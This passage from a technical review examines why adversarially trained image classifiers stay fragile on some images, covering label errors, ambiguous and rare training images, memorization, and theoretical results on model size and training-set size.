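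then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$. The proof is short. With that many images, every ball probably contains a wrong label, and two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any image in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

For 1,000 separate balls with 0.1% of the data each, an error rate of 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the theorem requires about 990,000 images, about 20 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. It requires so many because every ball must contain a wrong label. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, about 39% of the balls would contain one.

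### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial problem. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, then flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, all the images of a digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. With stronger noise, the network could tell the images apart and fitted every label. For some proportions of flipped labels, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply.

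Most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the mechanism predicts. After 20 iterations the network had a good decision boundary and few adversarial examples, but by iteration 160 it had fitted the wrong labels and had many more. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this late fitting is one reason why stopping training early improves robustness.

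The same thing happened on the full MNIST dataset when some training images had random labels. The error under attack rose much faster than the ordinary test error as the share of random labels grew.

Adversarial training avoids some of the damage by leaving some wrong labels unlearned. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network in the ordinary way and another adversarially. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But it still learned nearly 90% of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels, and about 8,100 of those were wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten.

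On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit the mislabelled training images that Sanyal and colleagues had found by eye. But these networks fail to fit far more than the mislabelled images. A ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 1 misclassified 14% of its own unperturbed training images, including unusual but correctly labelled ones. The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't apply to such a network. Wrong labels therefore explain the fragility of ordinary networks better than they explain why some images remain fragile after adversarial training.

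### Why clean labels are not enough

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that the shape of the boundaries networks learn also makes them vulnerable. They trained three small networks on two-dimensional data in well-separated blobs, with no wrong labels. All three learned simple boundaries that passed close to some blobs, although a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest training point kept a wide margin around every blob.

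They also improved robustness without correcting any labels. On CIFAR-100, they compared a network trained directly on the 20 groups of related classes with one trained on the 100 classes, whose scores they added up within each group. The second network had a lower error under attack at every attack strength they tried. Perhaps it had to learn more detailed features to tell the classes apart, and these also made the groups harder to confuse.

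The two causes can interact, because how much harm a wrong label does depends on what the model can represent. In another theorem, the data lie near whole numbers on a line, and the class depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the number is odd or even. A classifier that can only use rules of this kind cannot fit random label errors, so the correct labels, which are the majority, determine the rule it learns. It ends up perfectly robust to shifts of less than 1/4. A classifier made of intervals can instead fit each wrong label with a tiny interval around that point. It fits the training data perfectly and makes no test errors, but at least 10% of the data is vulnerable to arbitrarily small shifts.

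### How far the effect of a wrong label reaches

Taken literally, the mechanism can't explain any fragile CIFAR-10 test image at the usual budget of 8/255. It requires a training image with a different label within that distance of the test image, but the closest such pair that Yang and colleagues found is 56/255 apart. Their search included any mislabelled images, because they used the labels as given. A neighbourhood that holds 0.1% of the data must be much wider than the budget, and the 39% in the example is the chance that this wider neighbourhood contains a wrong label.

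Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, reached a similar difficulty from the theoretical side. They proved a more general law, which needs neither dense balls nor balls with a single class. Choose any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

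then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$ at budget $\rho$.

However, $N$ can be enormous. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2. Covering the whole space of possible images takes $5^{784}$ cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of $10^{784}$. A well-chosen region may need far fewer, but they found no way to reduce the number to near the size of a real training set. Yet Sanyal and colleagues' networks became much more fragile with only tens of thousands of images.

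The law is nearly tight for classifiers in general, so a better proof wouldn't close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where some classifier fits $1.01^d$ training images, including those with wrong labels, and is still almost perfectly robust. In 3,072 dimensions that is about 19 trillion images. The training images are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region around its image without making other images less robust.

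Real networks seem to spread the effect of a wrong label much further than they need to. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how with data on a line. To fit a wrong label, their classifier draws a T-shaped region. The stem is so narrow where it crosses the line that almost no other point falls inside it, but the wide top sits just above the line. Points on the line keep their correct labels until a small upward push moves them into the top of the T. Real photographs also fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, so a network could be right on nearly all photographs and wrong just beside them. The example shows that this is possible, but it is still a conjecture that trained networks behave this way, even those with a single hidden layer.

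One of their calculations shows that the law describes real networks poorly. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues' network reached an adversarial error of about 80% at a budget of 0.001 with 70% of the labels randomised, and at a budget of 0.004 with 10% randomised. Quadrupling the budget therefore had the same effect as randomising seven times as many labels. If the data had $k$ dimensions, the law would predict $4^k \approx 7$, which gives a $k$ of about 1.4, but CIFAR-10 images surely vary in more ways than that.

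### Natural label errors do less harm

These experiments flipped labels at random, whereas people tend to mislabel particular kinds of images. Paleka and Sanyal compared random and human errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using labels from an earlier project in which three people labelled each training image. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 and about 40% of CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet-34 to fit these labels perfectly, a second to fit labels with the same share of random errors, and a third to fit the original labels, then attacked all three with PGD.

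On both datasets, the network trained with random label errors was the most fragile. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human label errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. This is also the most direct evidence that cleaning the original dataset can't be expected to help much, because removing errors from 9% of the labels hardly changes robustness and the original dataset has far fewer errors left to remove.

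Human errors may be less harmful because they fall on unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that the images people had mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had higher memorization values than average, meaning that models had trouble with them unless trained on them. An unusual image has few neighbours. If only 0.001% of the data lies near a mislabelled image, the wrong label makes only that 0.001% vulnerable, however firmly the network learns it. In one example, Paleka and Sanyal proved that any classifier that fits random label errors has a large adversarial error, but that the same number of errors confined to a thinly populated half of the data can be almost harmless. Random errors are close to the worst case. Twice as many of them, with a somewhat larger training set, do at least half as much damage as errors chosen by an adversary.

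### How common wrong labels are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how often labels are wrong in standard test sets. An algorithm picked out images whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and five people looked at each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. This method found 15 wrong labels among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set.

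The next table compares the rates for three other datasets with the failures of the most robust models in Bunzel's survey. The last column is the share of these failures that would be due to wrong test labels if the model failed on every mislabelled image:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Wrong labels where people agreed on the suggested alternative | Best model's failures under attack | Failures on wrong labels, at most |
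|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.18% | 24.7% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | 3.18% | 55.2% | 11% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | 2.86% | 37.9% | 15% |

The true error rates may be higher, since people checked only the images the algorithm had picked out. But on CIFAR-10 they would have to be many times higher for wrong test labels to explain a large part of the failures. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the errors are common enough to affect a robustness score noticeably. Many of the ImageNet cases are not plain mistakes, though, because for 597 of the 2,916 images, most of the five people agreed that the image showed both the given class and the suggested one.

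Wrong labels can make nearby correct images fragile only if they are in the training set, which Northcutt and colleagues did not check. If the training sets have the same error rates as the sets they did check, the chance of at least one wrong label in a neighbourhood with 0.1% of the data is about 24% for CIFAR-10, 95% for CIFAR-100 and almost 100% for ImageNet. So there are enough errors for the mechanism to matter, at least on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, if networks spread the errors' effect widely and the errors fall on typical images. Paleka and Sanyal's results make it doubtful that the errors fall on typical images.

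### Images with uncertain labels

An image can have a defensible label and still be ambiguous. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured this with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how many people chose each class for every CIFAR-10 test image. If $\pi_k(x)$ is the share of people who chose class $k$ and $y$ is the official label, the label uncertainty of the image is

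$$u(x) = 1 - \pi_y(x) + \max_{k \neq y} \pi_k(x)$$

A picture labelled "cat" that 90% of people called a cat and 8% a dog scores 0.18. The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another class was as popular as the official label, and 2 if everyone chose the same other class.

More than 80% of the test images had an uncertainty score below 0.1, and only about 2% scored above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also report about 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 are above 0.7.) The mean score was below 0.1 over all images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the robust models on RobustBench misclassified. The images that more accurate models still misclassified had higher uncertainty, so ambiguous images seem to be among the last that models get right.

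Those averages are for errors on unperturbed images, not for fragile images. But another of their experiments makes it possible to estimate how many ambiguous images are fragile. Zhang and Evans took an adversarially trained network and left out the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty. Clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 59.5% to 60.4%. Working backwards gives approximate counts for the images they left out:

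| | All 10,000 test images | The 200 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 8,970 | about 120 |
| Still correct under attack | 5,950 | about 30 |
| Fragile | 3,020 | about 90 |
| Fragile share of correct images | 34% | about 75% |

Ambiguous images are thus about twice as likely to be fragile as other images that the network gets right, but they are so rare that they make up only about 3% of all fragile images. Rounding could throw off the counts for the 200 images by ten or so, which doesn't change this conclusion. A lower cut-off would include more fragile images, but also many that hardly anyone would call ambiguous.

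Zhang and Evans also estimated how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could be. They assumed that it misclassifies at least 8% of the images and that its errors are about as ambiguous as those of current models. They searched for the set of errors with the fewest other images within 8/255. The best set they found gives a robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with about 90% if the errors can be anywhere. At the time, the most robust model with that clean accuracy reached 66%. The 82% isn't a proven limit, because a better search might find a set of errors with fewer neighbours, and a model with fewer errors could exceed it. Even if 82% were the limit, ambiguous images wouldn't explain the 16-point gap between it and the most robust model.

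Common corruptions can make a clear image ambiguous. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a photograph of a dog gradually losing contrast. The fur, snout and ears fade, and the remaining silhouette could easily be a black cat's. Islam and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images in many ways and averaged the predictions of a group of classifiers. Under some corruptions, the spread of these predictions resembled the human disagreement in CIFAR-10H more closely than an existing method of simulating it did. So when a severe corruption changes a model's prediction, a person might also be unsure of the label. Perturbations of 8/255 are usually too small to make a person unsure.

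### Images that people recognise slowly

Even when people agree on what an image shows, some images take longer to recognise. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long people need to see an image to recognise it. The study used 4,771 images of household objects from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs that people took in their own homes. Each image appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts further visual processing, and the viewer picked one of 50 classes. Seven people saw each image at each of six durations, which gave 200,382 judgments. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers were right.

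Images that people recognised slowly were more often atypical, badly lit, partly hidden or blurred. Models were much less accurate on them, but people were almost 100% accurate in a laboratory version of the experiment that gave them 10 seconds per image. Most of these images therefore contain enough information to identify the object, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as bad data.

Three measures taken from networks could together predict about half of the variance in human difficulty. They were the C-score, the minimum perturbation, and prediction depth, which is the earliest layer from which a network's final prediction can be read off. The combined figure doesn't show how much each measure contributes.

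*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) compared these three measures and added a fourth, the network's raw score for the correct class. Volunteers saw ImageNet photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds, such as dog, frog or spider. They were right about 75% of the time on unmodified images. The researchers computed each measure with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with an adversarially trained one, then tested how well it predicted whether a volunteer would answer correctly.

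The adversarially trained network's score for the correct class was the best predictor of whether a response was correct. Its AUC in the main analysis was 0.72, which means that in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect response, the image behind the correct response has the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score also predicted better than the other measures combined, and adding them to it brought no improvement.

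The minimum perturbation therefore predicted human difficulty less well than a score that can be computed without an attack. Measuring it on the adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one helped only slightly, but the score for the correct class became a much better predictor after adversarial training. So a robust network's confidence seems to depend partly on the same features that people use, but an image's distance from the boundary adds little further information about human difficulty.

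Talbot and colleagues also confirmed the connection by perturbing photographs to raise the robust network's score for the correct class, the opposite of an attack. Human accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 84%, with the largest gains on the difficult images. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, and neither did perturbations computed from an ordinary network.

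These experiments support a limited version of the data-quality explanation. Some images are harder for both people and networks, which also fits Meding and colleagues' finding that people can often tell which images networks get wrong. But when an image is flashed for 17 milliseconds, people make mistakes even on pictures that are clear when they have more time to look, so the error rate of a quarter in that test doesn't show that a quarter of the images are poor.

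### Where robust models and people part ways

If fragile images were mostly unclear images, robust models and people should agree on the clear ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They paired up four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks in a pair confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes for a selection of the 1,008 pictures, with ten judging each one.

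People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other nine viewers matched a person's answer about 86% of the time. On the pictures designed for them, the four networks matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their average had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one matches the viewer. An individual network could still have scored higher, but none did clearly better than the others. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, no network's results were distinguishable from chance.

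The fairer test used 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had played no part in making the pictures. Their choices matched people's 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, well above chance but below the 85.9% achieved by the majority choice of other people. On average, two people made the same choice 81.3% of the time, a model and a person 67.3%, and two models 67.2%. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust models among the 17 matched people more often.

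Robust models can therefore misclassify or disagree about pictures that people find easy. These pictures are a special case, though, because a generator made them, they cover only eight classes, and Reznik and colleagues kept the ones the networks disagreed about most. The generator also wasn't limited to small changes to a photograph, so a model's errors on these pictures aren't a sign of fragility. To find out how often people struggle with fragile images, researchers would have to show them unperturbed photographs that a robust model classifies correctly but misclassifies under attack, alongside photographs of the same classes that it classifies correctly even under attack.

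## Rare images that look like another class

A clear, correctly labelled photograph can still be easy to corrupt if the training set contains few others like it. Suppose most training pictures of birds show small birds on branches, and only one shows an ostrich. A network can learn to label that picture "bird", and may then classify a new picture of an ostrich correctly too. But one picture provides little evidence of what ostriches have in common, and most long-legged brown animals in the training set are deer. A small perturbation may be enough to make the network label the new picture "deer".

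### Memorization value

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a network's prediction for a training image depends on having trained on that image. The memorization value of image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in training set $D$ is

$$\text{mem}(x_i) = \mathbb{P}\big(f(x_i; D) = y_i\big) - \mathbb{P}\big(f(x_i; D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}) = y_i\big)$$

If 99% of networks trained with the ostrich picture classify it as a bird, but only 30% of those trained without it do, its memorization value is 0.69. For a picture of a sparrow on a branch, the two figures might be 100% and 99%, which gives 0.01.

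Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set, because leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. For each image, they compared how often the roughly 2,800 networks trained on it classified it correctly with how often the other 1,200 did. The difference is usually close to one minus the C-score, because networks fit almost every image they train on. It was also similar across four architectures.

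Images with memorization values near 1 were a mixture of unusual, very ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Memorizing the unusual ones is useful, mostly for classifying test images that closely resemble them. Feldman and Zhang looked for test images whose accuracy depended on a memorized training image of the same class. They found 888 among CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the memorized training images they depended on lowered accuracy on the 888 from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

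### Rare images in adversarial training

*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether memorizing rare images also makes a model robust on related images. It calls a training image atypical if its memorization value is above 0.15. About 40% of CIFAR-100, over 50% of Tiny ImageNet and just over 10% of CIFAR-10 met this threshold. A test image counts as atypical if an atypical training image changes the model's accuracy on it by more than 0.15.

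They then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 and a larger wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Both learned to classify nearly all the atypical training images. Under PGD at 8/255, the ResNet-18 still got about 80% of these right, and the wide ResNet almost 100%. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed around 10% throughout training.

The training results are poor evidence of real learning, because Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, showed that networks can fit even adversarial examples with completely random labels. What matters is the test images. The next table shows the ResNet-18 at its most robust and at its most accurate point in training. The last column is calculated from the other two:

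| Test images | Point in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fragile share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Most robust | 90.6% | 59.0% | 35% |
| Typical | Most accurate | 88.3% | 51.0% | 42% |
| Atypical | Most robust | 29.5% | 7.7% | 74% |
| Atypical | Most accurate | 40.1% | 8.3% | 79% |

The network's correct predictions are about twice as likely to be fragile on atypical images as on typical ones. Part of the difference comes from how Xu and colleagues chose the images. They counted a test image as typical only if ordinarily trained networks get it right at least 80% of the time, so the typical group contains only easy images.

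Atypical images also explain less of the overall fragility than the 40% figure suggests, because that is their share of the training set. With nearly the same thresholds, Feldman and Zhang found only 888 test images that depend on a memorized training image. If Xu and colleagues' atypical test set has about 1,000 images, around 220 of them are fragile at the most robust point, which is only about 7% of the roughly 2,950 fragile images in the whole test set. Other rare test images have no close match in the training set, but networks will usually misclassify those without any attack, so there is no correct prediction for an attack to change.

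### The plate that looks like an apple

Atypical training images can also lower accuracy on typical test images. Xu and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on the typical training images (those with a memorization value below 0.02) plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. On typical test images, the fully trained network had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% when trained without atypical images, compared with 85% and 44% when trained with all of them.

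Xu and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from images with features of another class, which they call harmful images. For example, one picture of a plate in CIFAR-100 looks very much like an apple. If the network learns to call everything with those features a plate, it can no longer tell plates from apples, and ordinary apples become easier to misclassify. Benign atypical images are unusual but don't resemble another class, so learning them improves clean accuracy on similar images and does little harm to others.

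To find the harmful images, they compute a "poisoning score" for each perturbed training image $x'$ with label $y$:

$$q(x') = \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x')$$

where $f_t(x')$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$. (Nobody has tampered with these images. The name refers only to their effect.) A perturbed plate that the network calls an apple with 80% probability scores 0.8. If an atypical image is currently misclassified, its loss gets the weight $e^{-\alpha q}$, which is 0.45 for this plate when $\alpha$ is 1. All other images keep a weight of 1.

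Xu and colleagues combined these weights with an extra loss term that keeps typical images of different classes apart. Clean accuracy rose to 59.5%, from 56.9% with ordinary adversarial training stopped at its most robust point, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%. On atypical images, robust accuracy under PGD stayed below 10%.

Much of the harm seems to be part of robust overfitting. The ResNet-18's performance on typical test images fell only after about epoch 100, when the network began to fit more of the atypical training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw the same timing on CIFAR-10 in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Once their network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images under attack, its robust accuracy on test images dropped quickly, while its accuracy on the easiest training images didn't change. Stopping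 early avoids much of this harm, but it lowers clean accuracy on atypical images by about 11 points, as the table shows.

The evidence that the classes become mixed up inside the network is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that the average distance between the network's representations of different classes fell from 0.66 without atypical images to 0.59 with all of them. However, their formula is for cosine similarity, so a lower number would mean that the classes had moved apart. They probably left "one minus" out of the formula, because the figure rises throughout ordinary training, as a distance between classes should.

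In ordinary training, atypical images did no harm to typical ones, but Xu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy there.

### Five measures of how well an image represents its class

Memorization value is one of several ways to find unusual images. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five others, including the minimum perturbation, which they call adversarial distance:

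| Measure | What happens to a well-represented image |
|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | Only a large perturbation changes its predicted class |
| Holdout retraining | Its prediction hardly changes when the network continues training on other images |
| Ensemble agreement | Many different networks give it similar class probabilities |
| Model confidence | Networks give their predicted class a high probability |
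| Private training | Networks classify it correctly even when noise added during training hides the influence of single images |

The five measures were strongly correlated on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial distance agreed best with holdout retraining on the three smaller datasets, and with ensemble agreement and confidence on ImageNet. People's judgments also matched the rankings to some extent. When paid online workers picked the worst of nine MNIST digits of the same class, 25% of their choices were among the 10% of images with the smallest adversarial distances, compared with 10% by chance.

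Some fragile images are not unusual. Networks classify the digit 1 with very high confidence, yet small perturbations are enough to change the prediction. MNIST contains thousands of similar 1s, so rarity can't be the reason.

Carlini and colleagues also used disagreements between the measures to find two kinds of unusual image. "Memorized exceptions" get confident predictions from the ensemble but score low on the private-training measure and the two decision-boundary measures. In Fashion-MNIST, they include shirts that look like dresses, much like the plate that looks like an apple. "Uncommon submodes" score low on the private-training measure but high on other measures. They include all the 1s with serifs in the MNIST training set, which are rare but not ambiguous.

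They also measured how unusual images affect robustness in ordinary training, which Xu and colleagues did not. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on 5,000 well-represented images were about twice as robust as those trained on 5,000 outliers. But the networks trained on well-represented images were only about as robust as those trained on the full dataset, so outliers seem to do little damage when the training set also contains plenty of typical images.

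In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) later found only a weak relationship between memorization value and adversarial distance across 150 CIFAR-100 images. This is not strong evidence against a link between rarity and fragility, because they trained just one network without each image, which makes the memorization values very noisy.

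### Too few relatives or too close to another class

Xu and colleagues attribute the low robustness of atypical images to a lack of data. Each rare group is like a separate dataset with only one or a few training images, and in theory a network needs more examples to become robust than to become accurate. One training image of an ostrich may be enough for a network to recognise another ostrich, but not enough for it to learn which ostrich features remain reliable under attack.

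This fits the main result, since clean accuracy on atypical test images improved with training while robust accuracy did not. The distances between images also give a reason to expect it. Adversarial training protects the area within 8/255 of each training image, but two different photographs of ostriches are almost certainly further apart than that. Protecting one doesn't protect the other unless the network generalises from it, and a single example gives the network little to generalise from.

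But Xu and colleagues didn't vary the size of a rare group, and two other findings suggest that scarcity isn't the only cause. First, Kozal and colleagues trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes, alone or together with 10, 40 or 90 others, and found that memorization values for images in the original ten were higher when there were more classes. Yet each image had just as many similar images in its own class. They attribute the increase to the network's limited capacity. Another possible reason is that an unusual image has more classes it might resemble.

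Network size also matters. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) counted the training images that every one of 60 adversarially trained networks got wrong. With the same training data, there were 8,979 for a small architecture and 1,559 for a large one. Lee and Chung conclude that the small networks couldn't represent the features these images require. The larger networks may also have memorized more of the images, which wouldn't make similar test images robust.

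The best test would be to change how common a group of images is without changing what it looks like. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) built a suitable dataset for another purpose in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They used the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 as labels and gave the five original classes within each superclass 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, varying at random which of the five was rare. If scarcity is the cause, adversarially trained networks should lose robust accuracy faster than clean accuracy as an original class gets rarer, whichever class it is. If resemblance to another class is the cause, the same original classes should be fragile however many images they have.

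### Telling rare images from mislabelled ones

Wrong labels and rare images need different remedies. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, give the examples of a lobster in a cluttered scene and a crab labeled "lobster". The crab image only needs its label corrected, but for the lobster image the model needs better features or more pictures like it.

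Xu and colleagues don't separate atypical images from mislabelled ones in their experiments. They assume that CIFAR-100 has few or no wrong labels, but Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 5.85% of its test labels. At the same rate, about 2,900 of the training images would be mislabelled. If most of these have high memorization values, they could make up nearly 15% of the atypical images, and leaving out the atypical images would also remove them. Some of the improvement on typical images may therefore come from removing wrong labels.

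Maini and colleagues found a way to distinguish many of these rare images from mislabelled ones. They train a network on half of the data until it fits every label, then continue training on the other half and record when it stops predicting the given label for each image from the first half. Predictions for mislabelled images usually change first, because the other half contains many similar images with the right label. It contains few images similar to a rare one, so training on it has little effect on the rare image's prediction. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, the prediction for a mislabelled image changed before the prediction for a correctly labelled one in about 94% of random pairs.

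The method works less well for images that resemble another class. In a network trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, correctly labelled horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds were among the first images to be forgotten. The plate that looks like an apple would probably be forgotten early too, since the other half of the data contains many apples. During training, such an image has much the same effect as a mislabelled apple, and it may take a person to see that it is a plate.

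## Model size and the amount of training data

Some images may be fragile only because today's networks are too small, or were trained on too few images, to classify them robustly. If so, larger networks and more data should make those images robust. Scaling does raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but slowly, and the trend points to a ceiling somewhat below 100%. There is very little evidence about which individual images benefit.

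### Why robustness may need a larger network

Each training image is a point, and its perturbations within the budget fill a cube around that point. A robust classifier has to separate the cubes of different classes, while an accurate one only has to separate the points. A straight line that separates the points may cut through many of the cubes, and a boundary that avoids all the cubes can be much more complicated.

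Mądry and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to explain why adversarial training failed on small networks. On MNIST, they started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, then repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where the larger network was ten times as wide.

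A later theorem says how large a network has to be to fit its data smoothly. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as the image moves. If the constant is $L$ and an image's score is 1 above the decision threshold, no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can flip the prediction. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for $n$ training images of $d$ values each and a model $f$ with $p$ parameters,

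$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \widetilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $\epsilon$ is how far the model's training error is below that noise (not a perturbation budget), and $\widetilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million.

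The theorem assumes that the model's output depends smoothly on its parameters and that the model has fitted some of the noise in its labels. It uses squared error, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses. The most important assumption is isoperimetry, which roughly means that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all the data, as happens with points spread over a high-dimensional sphere.

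Without isoperimetry, the case for larger networks is much weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. This bound doesn't include $d$, so it stops mattering once a CIFAR-10 network has well over 50,000 parameters, as practically all do. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size, but $50{,}000^{1/3072}$ is only 1.004. Whether current networks are too small in this sense therefore depends on how closely photographs resemble points on a sphere. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

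A large Lipschitz constant wouldn't imply that any particular image is fragile. The constant depends on where the classifier's output changes fastest in the space of all possible images, which may be far from every photograph.

### Why robustness may need more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a training set can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. Their main model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with images drawn from

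$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

If $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single labelled image is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\epsilon \le 1/4$, about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ images are enough. When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$ and $\theta$ is random, nearly that many are also necessary. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ images, every learning algorithm, however large its model, has an expected error under attack of about one half, no better than always predicting the same class.

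The reason is similar to Goodfellow and colleagues' point about weighted sums. The simplest classifier uses the one training image as its list of weights, so each weight is the true class difference plus noise. This noise mostly cancels when the classifier labels a new unperturbed image, but an attacker can exploit it as much as the meaningful part of the weights. Averaging more training images shrinks the noise, so the attacker has less of it to exploit.

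For example, suppose $d$ = 3,072, $\sigma$ = 4.8, $\epsilon$ = 0.25, and the coordinates of the class centres are about 1 in size. A classifier learned from one image is right about 99% of the time without an attack and about 52% of the time under attack. A classifier learned from the average of five images is right about 99% of the time even under attack. High accuracy under attack therefore takes five times as many images here, rather than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as many, because $\epsilon^2$ is small. So we can't use the theorem to work out how many more images CIFAR-10 would need.

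A suitable model can also reduce the need for extra data. In Schmidt and colleagues' other setting, every value is either +1 or −1, a little like the black and white pixels of MNIST. One image is again enough for accuracy, but the number a linear classifier needs for robustness grows almost in proportion to $d$. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 erases any small perturbation, so it needs no more images for robustness than for accuracy. Adding this rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the data they needed.

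### Fitting the training images is not the obstacle

Schmidt and colleagues also adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified essentially all training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. On MNIST, accuracy under attack differed little between training and test images.

This network had enough capacity to fit its training set, but its robustness did not generalize well to new images. The networks that fitted nearly all the atypical CIFAR-100 images had the same problem. Too little capacity is a different problem, which large networks have mostly overcome. Mądry and colleagues saw it in the failures of very small networks, and Lee and Chung saw it in small networks that never learned thousands of their training images.

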